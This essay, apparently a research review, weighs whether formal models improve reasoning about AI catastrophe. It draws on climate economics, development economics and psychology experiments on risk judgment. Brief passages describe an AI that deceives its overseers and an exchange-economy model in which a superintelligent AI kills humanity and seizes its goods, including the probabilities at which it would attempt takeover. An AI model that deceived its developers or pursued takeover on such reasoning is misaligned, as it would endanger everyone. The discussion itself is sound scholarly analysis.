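# Does Formal Modeling Improve Reasoning About AI Catastrophe?

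## The dispute over modeling AI catastrophe, and the terms it uses

A formal model is a set of stated assumptions, in mathematics or code, from which conclusions follow by rule. Epidemiologists build such models for outbreaks, and engineers build them for reactor accidents. Economists, forecasters and AI safety researchers disagree about whether to build them for AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization caused by AI. No such event has happened, so modelers have no past cases from which to estimate its frequency. Supporters think that writing the assumptions down still improves reasoning, while critics think it makes guesses look scientific.

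In 2023 Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, used an appearance on the podcast EconTalk to challenge people who fear AI catastrophe to produce a mathematical model of it. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) relays the show's summary of his position, which is that people who expect AI to destroy mankind need a more convincing case and are too ready to give up freedom over a risk that is far from certain. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, transcribes two passages from the show. Cowen had asked well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world ends, and had concluded that after some 20 years of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done. Period. Flat out." He said that anyone can look at the models of COVID or climate change, decide whether to like them,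 and see how they do against data. He wanted people worried about AI to show their assumptions so that others could argue about them.

The common reply was that a simple argument needs no model. On this view, if a machine far more capable than people wants things that people also need, and can take them, algebra adds nothing. The reply also held that a modeler has enough free choices to get any result. These two objections are hard to reconcile, because the free choices hardly matter if every reasonable model gives the same answer, and if they do matter, the argument was not so simple.

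A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* gave a better reply. The commenter proposed going back 10 million years and trying to write a model, testable against data, in which the descendants of chimpanzees threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, and a sloth could have crushed a chimpanzee in a fight. No trend line pointed to the outcome, and one could have predicted it only with a speculative story about weapons. The example is a good answer to the demand for data but a weaker one to the demand for stated assumptions, because the story about weapons is itself an assumption that somebody could have written down.

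The lack of a model also does not mean that things will be fine. In another essay, Cowen had written that no one is good at predicting the longer-term effects of radical new technologies. Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that things sometimes happen soon even when people have no idea when to expect them.

Some people tried to give Cowen what he asked for. One sent him a home-made simulation in which alignment, the match between an AI's goals and its makers' intentions, rises at first and then drops quickly once the AI's skill at deception exceeds human capacity for oversight. Cowen and the sender agreed that it was cool but not evidence. Cowen had also asked for a refereed paper with "a formal model or calibration of some sort" showing that the risk is fairly high. *Where's the foom?*, a LessWrong post prompted partly by that request, lists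 the three papers people offered. Only *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, contains much of a model. It assigns a probability to each condition in a chain and multiplies them together. That counts as a model under the definition above, so "not a single model" was an overstatement. Cowen seems to have wanted something more like an economic model, in which the catastrophe results from actors' incentives instead of simply being assigned a probability.

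One commenter on *Where's the foom?* objected that the physicists who asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere had physics to calculate with, whereas no general science of intelligence exists. The post's author replied that the Los Alamos physicists had no complete science of society either, and did not need one to work out the step that mattered.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the same complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, where they still found "no standard argument to respond to" among people who fear AI. The question is now also a legal one, because the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of the most advanced systems to model systemic risks by "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there is no consensus on what those methods are.

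### A model in three lines

Most of the vocabulary fits into a very small example, with numbers invented for the purpose:

- Yearly risk of catastrophe: 1%
- Number of years: 50
- Chance of surviving all of them: (1 − 0.01)^50, or about 60.5%

The 1% and the 50 are parameters, numbers that somebody puts into the model. The 1% is also a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The risk in year 30 applies only if the world got through the first 29 years, so fifty years at 1% a year give a 39.5% chance of catastrophe, not 50%.

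The 60.5% is a point estimate, a single number given as the model's answer. Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs to see which ones affect that answer. Here, the probability of survival rises to 77.8% if the yearly risk is halved and falls to 36.4% if it is doubled.

A structural assumption is a choice about what the model contains and how its parts connect, as opposed to its numbers. The main one here is that the risk stays the same every year. Suppose instead that people learn to handle the technology, and the risk starts at 1% but shrinks by a tenth each year. Fifty-year survival is then about 90.5%, a larger change than either halving or doubling the risk produced. Survival also barely falls after year fifty, whereas with a constant risk it heads toward zero, whether the yearly risk is 1% or 0.01%. This is a structural result, meaning a conclusion about direction, shape or dependence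 that holds over a range of parameter values.

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's conclusion. For example, two people might both put this year's risk of catastrophe at 1%, but one might put the chance of surviving the next fifty years at 60% and the other at 90%. Their crux may be whether the annual risk will fall. Some researchers use a stricter definition. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked AI skeptics and people concerned about AI to look for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would, in expectation, most change each group's forecast of catastrophe by 2100.

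### Four claims and what would test them

People who favor modeling tend to conflate several claims. It helps to separate them, since a model can succeed at one and fail at another.

They claim first that writing a model exposes hidden assumptions. An intuitive judgment rests on unwritten assumptions, which form an implicit model. The modeler Joshua Epstein has argued that anyone who pictures how events will unfold is already using one. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, hold that building a risk model clarifies assumptions and reveals gaps in the evidence before anyone has finished adding numbers. This is the judgment of people who build models, and it has not been tested by measurement. The claim would have better support if a modeler or reader found a premise they had relied on without noticing and could point to the line where it enters the model. It would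 have less support if nobody noticed premises in published models that strongly affect the answer, or if careful prose exposed the same premises just as well.

An example from the same workshop supports both sides. Most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, because a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Correcting the assumption is laborious, since five parameters make ten pairs to consider and ten make forty-five. An outsider can see the assumption in the model's structure and challenge it, as supporters of modeling promised. But the modelers had looked at the same structure and mostly left the assumption in place.

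Supporters also say that modeling helps people find cruxes. If so, two people who fill in the same model should be able to trace most of their disagreement to one or two inputs, and news about those inputs should change their conclusions. The claim would be wrong if the disagreement were spread across many inputs, or if people agreed on the inputs but kept their old conclusions. There is some reason for modest expectations, since one of the best short-term cruxes that Rosenberg and colleagues found would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. But their participants compared forecasting questions rather than filling in a common model, so the figure is better evidence of how much a single near-term question can settle than of what people can find by modeling.

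Another comment on *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* shows what success might look like. Much of the argument about AI risk depends on self-improvement, the idea that an AI could improve its own ability to improve itself. In the video game Factorio, mining machines dig up the material for more mining machines, and their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. An optimizing compiler, which translates code into a form that runs efficiently, can also work on its own code, but each round makes it only slightly better and growth never becomes explosive. The two processes differ in the curve that relates resources invested to capability gained, and two people arguing about "self-improvement" may really disagree about that curve. The commenter offered $300 for an explicit model of it and proposed a sanity check, which is that a model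 may need more work if it implies that a self-improving AI should have killed everyone in 1982.

Formal modeling can also correct arithmetic errors. Many people multiply a 1% yearly risk by a hundred years and conclude that the event is certain, when the right answer is about 63%. A more interesting claim is that people who break a hard question into parts and calculate the answer do better than people who guess. Testing this requires questions with known answers. The claim gains support if the people who calculate get closer to the truth. Evidence against it would be that small errors in the parts multiply into a worse total, or that people adjust the inputs until the output matches the number they started with. Even if calculating proved more accurate than guessing, correct multiplication would not fix a bad input.

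The most ambitious claim for modeling is that it yields structural results nobody would have guessed. The economist Charles Jones, who modeled the tradeoff between AI-driven growth and extinction risk, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that one result was a surprise. If AI also halves mortality, the existential risk that people would accept rises from 4% to 25% or more. Such a result supports the claim if informed people fail to predict it, if it holds in models built on different assumptions, and if the modeler did not put it in by hand. The simulation that Cowen received is a doubtful case, because its fall in alignment may only restate an assumption about deception.

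None of these tests measures whether anyone changed their mind. A person can change their mind after reading a model and end up further from the truth because the chart looked authoritative.

### The objections

Critics say that nobody can measure a model's inputs, that its output looks more certain than any of those inputs, and that its structure may leave out whatever matters most.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the complaint about inputs in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, whose subtitle describes speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". The fullest version of these criticisms comes from climate economics, one of the fields Cowen held up as an example to people worried about AI. In *Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2013) judged the models that combine climate and economic forecasts "close to useless as tools for policy analysis".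 Modelers choose some inputs arbitrarily, such as the rate at which to discount the future, and those choices have huge effects on the answer, so its precision is illusory. The models also provide no information about catastrophic outcomes, which Pindyck thinks matter most.

Modelers usually defend their models by replacing each unknown number with a range of possible values and running the model thousands of times on random draws, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. Pindyck argued in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* that this "would buy us nothing". *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018), posted on Cowen's own blog, Marginal Revolution, five years before the EconTalk episode, quotes his reason, which is that economists know neither the right distributions for the parameters nor the right equations. Pindyck instead recommends a simple sensitivity analysis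 on the key parameters, which he considers more informative and more transparent. So one of the harshest critics of big models still sees a use for small ones, and his objection is stronger against point estimates than against writing assumptions down.

AI risk modelers concede much of this. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that extra detail gives a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. They also noted that a model covering only some of the ways things could go wrong may give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can still help somebody choose between safeguards, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

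### What each kind of evidence can show

The evidence on whether modeling improves reasoning about AI catastrophe is all indirect. Actuaries can check a flood model against flood records, but nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe this way, and waiting for the outcomes would defeat the purpose of modeling them.

Theorists can establish by argument what a written model makes possible, such as a stranger finding its faulty premise, but not how often this happens. They can prove that a conclusion follows from certain premises, but the proof doesn't show whether the premises hold or whether reading it improves anyone's reasoning. Experimenters can, at least in principle, test whether a formula improves reasoning by giving it to some people and not others, then scoring both groups against known answers. But the questions with known answers are mostly ordinary ones, so the results may not apply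 to questions about extinction.

Work on AI risk itself is more directly relevant but harder to score. When researchers break the case for catastrophe into steps, readers can see which steps the researchers doubt, but not whether the overall estimate is right. Studies that bring together people who disagree can show whether using numbers helps them find the cruxes of their disagreement and whether they then converge, though they may converge on a mistake. Forecasters who describe how a model changed their minds can show that this happens and how. But they cannot say what they would have believed without the model, and forecasters who learned nothing from their models have less reason to write about it. A public model with adjustable inputs lets readers see which inputs most affect the result, but counting visitors does not show whether they reason better afterward.

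Other fields have longer records of using formal models to inform decisions. During the Cold War, analysts at RAND, an American research institute, used models to advise on nuclear strategy, where the stakes were comparable, but there is no Cold War without those models to compare it with. Governments that require a formal analysis before they adopt a rule provide many cases, including some where the officials had no enthusiasm for the exercise. Studying these cases avoids some of the bias that comes from studying only people who chose to use models. However, some officials write the analysis after they have made the decision, and it is hard to tell from their paperwork whether the modeling failed or they failed to use it.

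## The argument from method: a vague view is also a model

The broadest case for modeling has nothing to do with AI. Joshua Epstein, who builds computer simulations of epidemics and other social processes, sets it out in *Why Model?* (2008), roughly as follows:

- Anyone who projects how an epidemic, a war or a migration will unfold is running some model of it.
- While the model stays in that person's head, nobody else can see its assumptions, check that they are consistent or work out what they imply.
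- Once the model is on paper, other people can do all of this, and can also vary the inputs to find out which ones matter.
- So nobody can choose whether to have a model, only whether to write it down.

A few weeks later, in his Brookings Institution talk *Modeling Social Behavior* (2008), Epstein added that unwritten models are especially dangerous in social matters, because people's intuitions there are so strong.

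The argument works well against a double standard. Someone who expects AI to turn out fine because earlier technologies did is projecting the future, as is someone who expects extinction. Epstein's reply is "Can you validate yours?" when such a person asks whether a modeler can validate a model.

But this argument shows only that a written model is easier to criticize. A written model can be badly wrong even when a hunch is right. To conclude that the written model is better, Epstein would also need to show that people write down their thinking accurately and that someone competent reads it. He claims less than this. He says that models do not remove the need for judgment, and he lists sixteen uses for them other than prediction. For example, plate tectonics explains earthquakes but does not predict when the next one will come.

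### The cost of putting a view into equations

The economist Paul Krugman agrees that people have no alternative to models, but in *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics* he describes what a field can lose by insisting on formal ones. In the 1940s and 1950s, some economists had an explanation for why poor countries stay poor. A modern factory is profitable only if its market is large, and the market is large only if many people already earn modern wages. A country can therefore stay stuck even though everyone would gain if all its industries modernized together. Paul Rosenstein-Rodan set out the idea in words in 1943. It depended on economies of scale, meaning that large factories produce more cheaply than small ones, and nobody then knew how to model a whole economy of such firms. As economists came to expect models, they dropped the idea. It seemed "not so much wrong as meaningless"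 by the 1970s, when Krugman was a student.

Krugman compares this with European maps of Africa. Fifteenth-century mapmakers filled the interior from travelers' tales, so their maps showed Timbuktu and the River Niger, but also people with mouths in their stomachs. Later mapmakers accepted only what reliable informants had measured. They drew excellent coastlines but left the interior blank, removing real rivers as well as imaginary people.

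In 1989 Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny wrote the missing model, which Krugman condenses to three pages. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose 100 workers are available to make each good, and they make 100 units by traditional methods. The price and the traditional wage are both 1. A modern factory needs 40 workers to run at all, plus 0.4 of a worker for each unit, and it must pay a wage of 1.4.

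- **One factory modernizes alone.** It still sells 100 units, for which it needs 80 workers. It earns 100, pays 112 in wages and loses money.
- **Every industry modernizes at once.** The same 100 workers now make 150 units of each good. Each factory pays 140 in wages and earns 150, because people now have more to spend.

So the poor economy and the rich one can both last. But if the modern wage is 1.2, the lone factory makes a profit and the trap disappears. If the wage is 1.6, modernizing is never profitable.

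Krugman says the story had sounded as if it must be true when told in words, and the model showed that it might be true, depending on measurable quantities. He also reports that the result was not obvious even to specialists. Economists had thought the story was nonsense because sensible firms would adopt better technology, while others had assumed it required a complicated mixture of culture and irrationality. This is one economist's recollection, but it is a specific example of what Epstein promises.

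The gain came 46 years after Rosenstein-Rodan's paper. Meanwhile, theorists wrote many papers on a rival model by Arthur Lewis, which had weak evidence but needed only tools they already had. People who model AI risk face the same temptation to study what their tools can handle. An economist knows how to write down growth and consumption but has no standard equation for an AI that deceives its developers, and readers may assume that a danger missing from the model doesn't exist. Krugman still thinks that the insistence on models was right and that the loss was temporary, but that is less comforting for anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years.

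Some knowledge may be impossible to write down. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, says he relies on many rules of thumb of the form "actions like this tend to turn out badly", which come from experiences that he finds hard to examine and harder to share. When someone who thinks this way has to give a reason, they may offer a single weak one, and the listener wrongly concludes that they have no others. Karnofsky warns against confusing transparent thinking with rational thinking. Krugman gives an example from meteorology, where folk wisdom held that certain clouds mean a storm is coming. Scientists paid little attention to the look of the sky until 1919, when a group of Norwegians found that the folk wisdom was right.

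But the people who read the clouds had seen a lot of storms. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so nobody has had the chance to develop a feel for one. The case for tacit knowledge is stronger for parts of the problem that recur, such as how companies behave when a rival is about to release a product.

### Arithmetic on invented numbers

Scott Alexander's *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (Slate Star Codex, 2013) defends doing the calculation even when someone who has written the view down has no data for the inputs. Its main example is a puzzle about breast cancer screening. In the usual version, 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. Most doctors guess that a woman with a positive result has about an 80% chance of cancer. The right answer is 7.8%, because false alarms far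 outnumber detected cancers.

Alexander then imagines a doctor who cannot remember how common the disease is. If she guesses 3% instead of 1%, the formula gives about 20%, which is wrong but much closer to the truth than 80%. Even a guess of 10%, ten times too high, gives 48%, so the right formula with a bad input can still be more accurate than an expert's intuition.

In the screening puzzle, Bayes' theorem is the undisputed way to combine the three numbers, and the doctor knows two of them. Pindyck's *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* describes a field where people don't know the formula either. William Nordhaus's DICE, a leading climate model, bases lost output on the square of the temperature rise, but Pindyck points out that neither theory nor data favors the square over the cube. Simplified versions of the two curves can both give a loss of 2% of output at 2°C of warming,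 yet at 6°C the square gives a loss of about 16% and the cube about 36%. AI risk looks more like the climate case than like the screening puzzle.

Alexander wants made-up models only as a second opinion, and notes that a person who trusts them completely can end up giving everything to a cult that promises a large enough reward. One commenter on Slate Star Codex said that anyone who makes up numbers has a duty to do a sensitivity analysis. Another objected that "a 5% chance" sounds as if it came from a technical manual, whereas listeners can tell from "a fairly small chance" that the speaker hasn't looked into it. Alexander accepted both points, but added that demanding a sensitivity analysis might put people off using numbers at all. His test is whether people make smaller errors with made-up numbers than without them. Psychologists have tested this in many experiments, though on more ordinary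 judgments.

Karnofsky worries about calculations in which one invented number is enormous. He contrasts sequence thinking, in which a person builds a single chain of estimates and accepts whatever conclusion it gives, with cluster thinking, in which a person looks at the decision from several perspectives and limits how much any shaky one can influence it, however dramatic its conclusion. His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research toward space colonization. A sequence thinker might cut the estimated value of the space charity by 95% because the numbers are speculative, by 75% for doubts about the organization, by 80% because experts prefer the other charity, and by another 95% because charities of its kind have a poor track record. Together these discounts divide the estimate by 8,000, but the space charity still wins if the estimate started with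 trillions of future lives. A cluster thinker would count the calculation as one point in the space charity's favor and probably choose the vaccines.

Cluster thinking also challenges Epstein's claim that everyone already runs a model. A cluster thinker can choose the vaccines without forming a view on how likely space colonization is. The choice may come from a habit of weighing reasons, with no hidden projection to write down.

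Karnofsky thinks that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, but that the world needs more sequence thinking because people can discuss and correct a written chain of reasoning. At GiveWell, he says, cost-effectiveness estimates probably did more good by making the staff clarify and debate their views than by showing which charities were best. This division of labor seems sensible, but cluster thinkers usually demand more evidence for strange conclusions, so an argument that humanity may soon die out starts at a disadvantage whether or not it is sound. Karnofsky admits that he at first resisted some arguments about global catastrophic risks because they looked like naive chains of logic. He later decided that people had researched them more thoroughly than he had realized.

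### The illusion of knowledge

The strongest opposition comes from people who have watched models influence policy. Pindyck addresses Epstein's argument directly. Defenders of climate models had asked him whether experts also have implicit mental models, and whether it would be better to make these explicit. He answers that big models make almost nothing explicit to their users. Policymakers, he says, see assumptions go in and results come out, and they trust the results because a computer produced them.

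Pindyck gives the example of the "Limits to Growth" models of the early 1970s. They rested on a short argument that resources are finite, economies need them, they will soon run out, and living standards will then collapse. The argument ignored that people use less of a resource and look for substitutes as its price rises. In his account, the computer models added some growth rates to this argument and made it seem much more credible. The models were open to criticism, and economists such as Nordhaus did criticize them, as Epstein would hope. This helped the readers who could follow the criticism, but the argument still gained ground with the press and the public.

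Pindyck also thinks the models hide the real source of disagreement. Nordhaus estimated the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one more ton of carbon dioxide, at $11, while Nicholas Stern's results implied more than $200. According to *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, the main reason for the gap is that Nordhaus discounted the future at a higher rate, so the model is "almost a distraction". Although one could credit modeling with identifying this crux, anybody who knew that most climate damage lies decades away could have found it without a large simulation.

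Pindyck proposes asking experts for a few catastrophic outcomes and their probabilities. They might give a 20% chance of losing 10% of GDP in fifty years, a 10% chance of losing 30% and a 5% chance of losing half. The expected loss is then 7.5% of GDP. An analyst discounts this to the present and divides it by the emissions cuts needed to avoid it. The discount rate still matters a lot, since a dollar of damage fifty years away is worth 61 cents today at 1% a year and 9 cents at 5%. Pindyck concedes that this too is a model, so he and Epstein disagree about how much modeling to add to the assumptions.

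Climate modelers replied that he was blaming the models for the state of the science. John Weyant (2014) had already argued that such models were useful in policy discussions despite the uncertainty in their results. *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Metcalf and Stock, 2017) summarizes Weyant's later reply, which was that most of that uncertainty comes from gaps in scientific and economic knowledge and that modelers should get better at reporting it.

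Metcalf and Stock reply by describing what happens when officials have no agreed model. In 2006 the US agency that sets fuel economy standards judged the value of cutting carbon emissions too uncertain to include, so it counted the value as zero. In 2008 a federal appeals court rejected this as arbitrary, because the value was "certainly not zero". The agency then proposed $7 a ton, the average of zero and an estimate of $14. A few months later it recommended two figures, $2 for damage within the United States and $33 for damage worldwide. The government eventually ran three models many thousands of times each and pooled the results. The answers differed strikingly between models, which counts against Pindyck's view that the choice of model hardly matters. But lowering the discount rate from 5% to 3% also nearly quadrupled the estimate for 2020.

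An earlier paper, Metcalf and Stock's *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy* (2015), compared the models with five alternatives, including expert judgment, and found the models the best tool available. One of its criteria, though, was whether courts would regard the resulting number as arbitrary, a test that an inaccurate number could pass. The paper's most persuasive point is that officials who leave out an uncertain harm have in effect set it at zero, and this applies to AI as much as to carbon. But everyone in the carbon dispute agreed that another ton does some damage, whereas people who argue about AI often disagree about whether a given restriction would make the world safer at all.

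Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Pindyck. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they allow three ways to justify a probability. A forecaster can count similar past events, as car insurers do, or can calculate from a trusted theory, or, failing both, can rely on personal judgment. Theory works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. For extinction caused by AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find no similar events and no trusted theory, which leaves only judgment.

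If one forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at one in a million, good track records on ordinary questions cannot show which of them to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this person does worse than one who reports the true probabilities.

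Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint is about numbers with no model behind them. They read the explanations that forecasters gave in a large tournament on existential risk and found no quantitative models, just the kind of speculation that anyone might offer. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons. Epstein could agree with all this and conclude that the forecasters should write their models down. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that even a forecaster with a good model must allow for the chance that it is wrong, and no model can supply that probability. This is also true of bridge models, but engineers have tested most of what goes into them, whereas an estimate of the risk of AI extinction may depend almost entirely on untested assumptions. The objection is strong against basing a law on a point estimate, but weaker against using a model to find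 out what people disagree about. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't object to forecasting as an academic activity.

### Two attempts to put extinction into economics

One answer to Cowen's challenge came from the author of a new blog called Crossing the Rubicon, who set out to use a model that any economist would recognize. It starts with a textbook exchange economy, in which consumers each own some goods and trade them at prices that balance supply and demand. Nobody produces anything. The author makes one of the consumers a superintelligent AI and gives it an extra choice, k, before trading begins. If k = 0, it trades like everyone else. If k = 1, it kills all the others and takes their goods. Its budget is then:

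Value of what the AI consumes = (1 − k) × value of its own goods + k × value of all goods

The author proves that there is always an equilibrium in which the AI kills everyone, and that no other equilibrium is better for the AI. The proof is short, because an AI that has taken everything cannot get any more. The author admits that adding the option to seize everything "feels almost like cheating" and that the model reveals no subtle mechanism. The model is meant to press skeptics to say which assumption they think is wrong. The author expects three answers: AI will not be able to kill everyone, people will give it safer goals, or AI systems will not behave like maximizers of a single goal.

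The model does have some of this effect, since it exposes a conflict in its author's own argument. The author says that an AI might spare humanity if it would get everything it wanted anyway, and considers an AI that can have enough a promising route to safety. But the model rules out such an AI. It assumes that the AI always prefers more of every good and that everyone else starts with some of each, so killing them always leaves it better off. A reader can find this conflict by comparing two lines, and would have had more trouble finding it in an essay. One commenter noticed that the model also leaves out production. If people can produce things, an AI that kills them loses everything they would have made.

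The model is much less useful for the most obvious objection, that AI will not be able to take over. It assumes that seizure uses no resources and always works. Suppose instead that seizure succeeds with probability q, that failure leaves the AI with nothing, and that there is only one good. An AI that would otherwise have a tenth of the world's supply, and values each extra unit equally, attempts a takeover if q is above 10%. If its utility is the square root of what it consumes, so that extra goods matter less as it gets richer, the threshold rises to about 32%. Whether the AI attempts a takeover now depends on q, much as Krugman's poverty trap went from certain to possible. But the skeptics were arguing about q all along. The model covers the exchange economy, which was easier to formalize, and the author leaves AI's capabilities for another post. The model is only a little better than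 the author's own list of objections at getting skeptics to identify where they disagree.

Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, made a broader case for using economic tools on extinction in his Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania in May 2026. The published text, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), starts from a standard formula for the value of the future:

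W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

Here W is expected welfare, c_t is consumption at time t, u is the utility people get from it, and ρ is the rate at which the formula discounts the future. Leigh adds S_t, which equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. Consumption falls in a depression or a war and later recovers, but extinction is permanent, so all later welfare is lost. Leigh concludes that governments should consider how a new technology affects the hazard rate as well as output.

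Writing the formula down exposes some assumptions. Economists often discount at 3% to 5% a year. Leigh points out that if 5% is applied to lives, one person today outweighs 8 billion people living five hundred years from now (the actual figure is about 39 billion). Hardly anyone would accept that, and few would have noticed it without doing the arithmetic. The formula also gives a world without people a value of zero, which leaves out other animals. Leigh discusses them separately and mentions an argument that most wild animals may suffer more than they flourish.

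Other equations in the lecture add less. Leigh writes the probability of extinction as rising with dangerous capability and falling with defensive capacity, but he gives no units for either and no way to measure them. His reasons for thinking societies spend too little on safety do not depend on the equation: future people cannot vote or buy insurance, countries hope that others will pay, and companies earn more from capability than from safeguards.

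Leigh accepts that catastrophic risk involves Knightian uncertainty, meaning that nobody can assign probabilities as an insurer would. He still thinks abandoning cost–benefit analysis would be a mistake, because economists would lose a disciplined way to reckon with the scale of the loss. That is a fair answer about the stakes, which an economist can estimate without knowing how likely extinction is. But a government deciding how much to spend on a particular safeguard also needs to know how much that safeguard would lower the hazard rate, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies to that estimate.

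## Experiments on how people judge the size of a risk

Scott Alexander's defense of made-up numbers depends on people making larger errors when they don't calculate. Psychologists and economists have measured some of these errors, though mostly with questions about birds, refugees and epidemics. Two are directly relevant to catastrophe. People's concern hardly grows with the number of lives at stake, and they expect exponential growth to be far slower than it is.

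### Birds, refugees and the number of lives

After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected the government to claim damages on behalf of people who had never been there but cared about the place. Economists estimate such losses by asking people how much they would pay to prevent them. Exxon hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute to test this method. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports the results.

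The team asked three separate groups of people what they would pay to keep migratory birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. The number of birds was 2,000 for one group, 20,000 for another and 200,000 for the third. All three gave "essentially the same answer". The averages that later writers usually quote are $80, $78 and $88. Valuing a harm or benefit almost the same however many people or lives it involves is called scope insensitivity. A companion survey, which compared preventing small oil spills with preventing all of them, had a similar result.

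Exxon stood to gain from this finding, although William Desvousges later recalled that he had expected the survey to pass such an easy test. A more serious problem is that each person saw only one number, and few people know whether 20,000 birds is a lot. The economist Michael Hanemann also pointed out in 1994 that the questionnaires described the three figures as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population, which all sound small. Kevin Boyle, a member of the original team, wrote in a foreword to the 2010 edition that shoppers can at least compare their options. When later researchers let people compare different levels of harm, the answers varied more with the amount of harm, though Boyle noted that this method may exaggerate what people would really pay.

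Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, held the number of lives saved constant and changed the size of the group they came from. In one study, 162 students at the University of Oregon considered sending a water-purification plane to camps for Rwandan refugees. The plane would keep about 1,500 people alive wherever it went, which was 45% of the disease victims in a camp of 11,000 people but only 2% in a camp of 250,000. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated the benefit at 6.46 for the small camps and 4.54 for the large ones. They would have sent the plane to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large ones 59% of the time. The researchers had excluded the 17% of students who thought the plane would save more people in a small camp, so this mistake does not explain the gap.

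Another study asked 165 students how many lives a new treatment must save to deserve $10 million. About 65% of them required more lives saved when the disease killed more people. Their median requirement was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 lives for one that killed 290,000. Someone with those standards would fund a treatment that saved 9,000 people from the first disease but not one that saved 90,000 from the second.

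The same students did much better when they saw three treatments side by side, with the deaths before and after each one. More than 60% ranked them by the number of lives saved, and only about 16% by the proportion saved. A simple written comparison seems to have removed much of the problem, though the tasks also differed in other ways. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on how large different wars seem. Perceived size grew with the number of deaths raised to the power 0.32, so a war that killed nine times as many people seemed only about twice as large. When the researchers gave the same totals as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, so perceived size grew almost in proportion to the number of deaths.

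### Exponential growth

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people exponentially growing series, as numbers or graphs, and asked them to continue the series by intuition. In many conditions, two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, summarize the pattern with a formula. If a quantity follows y = e^(bx), it grows by a factor of e^b at each step. People extrapolated as if the factor were αe^(βb), with α close to 1 and β typically below 0.2. If something doubles every year, a person with an α of 1 and a β of 0.2 expects it to grow by about 15% a year and be about four times as large after ten years, when it will actually be 1,024 times as large.

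*On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) criticizes the 1975 experiment as flawed research that scientists cited increasingly often during the Covid pandemic. But newer experiments also find that people underestimate exponential growth. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), participants in March 2020 guessed the number of known cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7% on average. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), 122 people made predictions from 20 graphs, and their predictions were also much too low, even though the pandemic had made exponential growth a daily topic. Some predictions were nearly correct when the graph had a logarithmic scale, on which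 exponential growth looks like a straight line.

*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020) reports another Covid experiment, in which participants estimated how many cases a fast-growing epidemic would cause, how many a slower one would cause, and how many cases people would avoid by slowing it down. The third answer should equal the first minus the second. Among those who estimated the avoided cases first, 66% in one version and 76% in another gave a number smaller than the difference between their other two estimates, so they underestimated the benefit of acting early even by their own standards. Writing down a model should expose this kind of inconsistency.

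People misjudge exponential growth partly because they slip in the arithmetic, which a calculator can fix, and partly because they don't understand the problem, which it can't. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) separate the two in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*. In their experiment, which paid people for accuracy, participants greatly overestimated how accurate they were, and the amount they would pay for help with the arithmetic had little to do with how much it would help them. Changing how the problem is presented may help more. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) presented growing quantities as shrinking ones, such as the land available per person instead of the number of people per unit of land. The errors shrank considerably, and with numerical series about a quarter of participants reached the correct standard.

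All these experiments used a process that was exponential or close to it. Someone who doubts that AI self-improvement would be exponential may have no trouble with the arithmetic of exponential growth.

### Judgments about extinction

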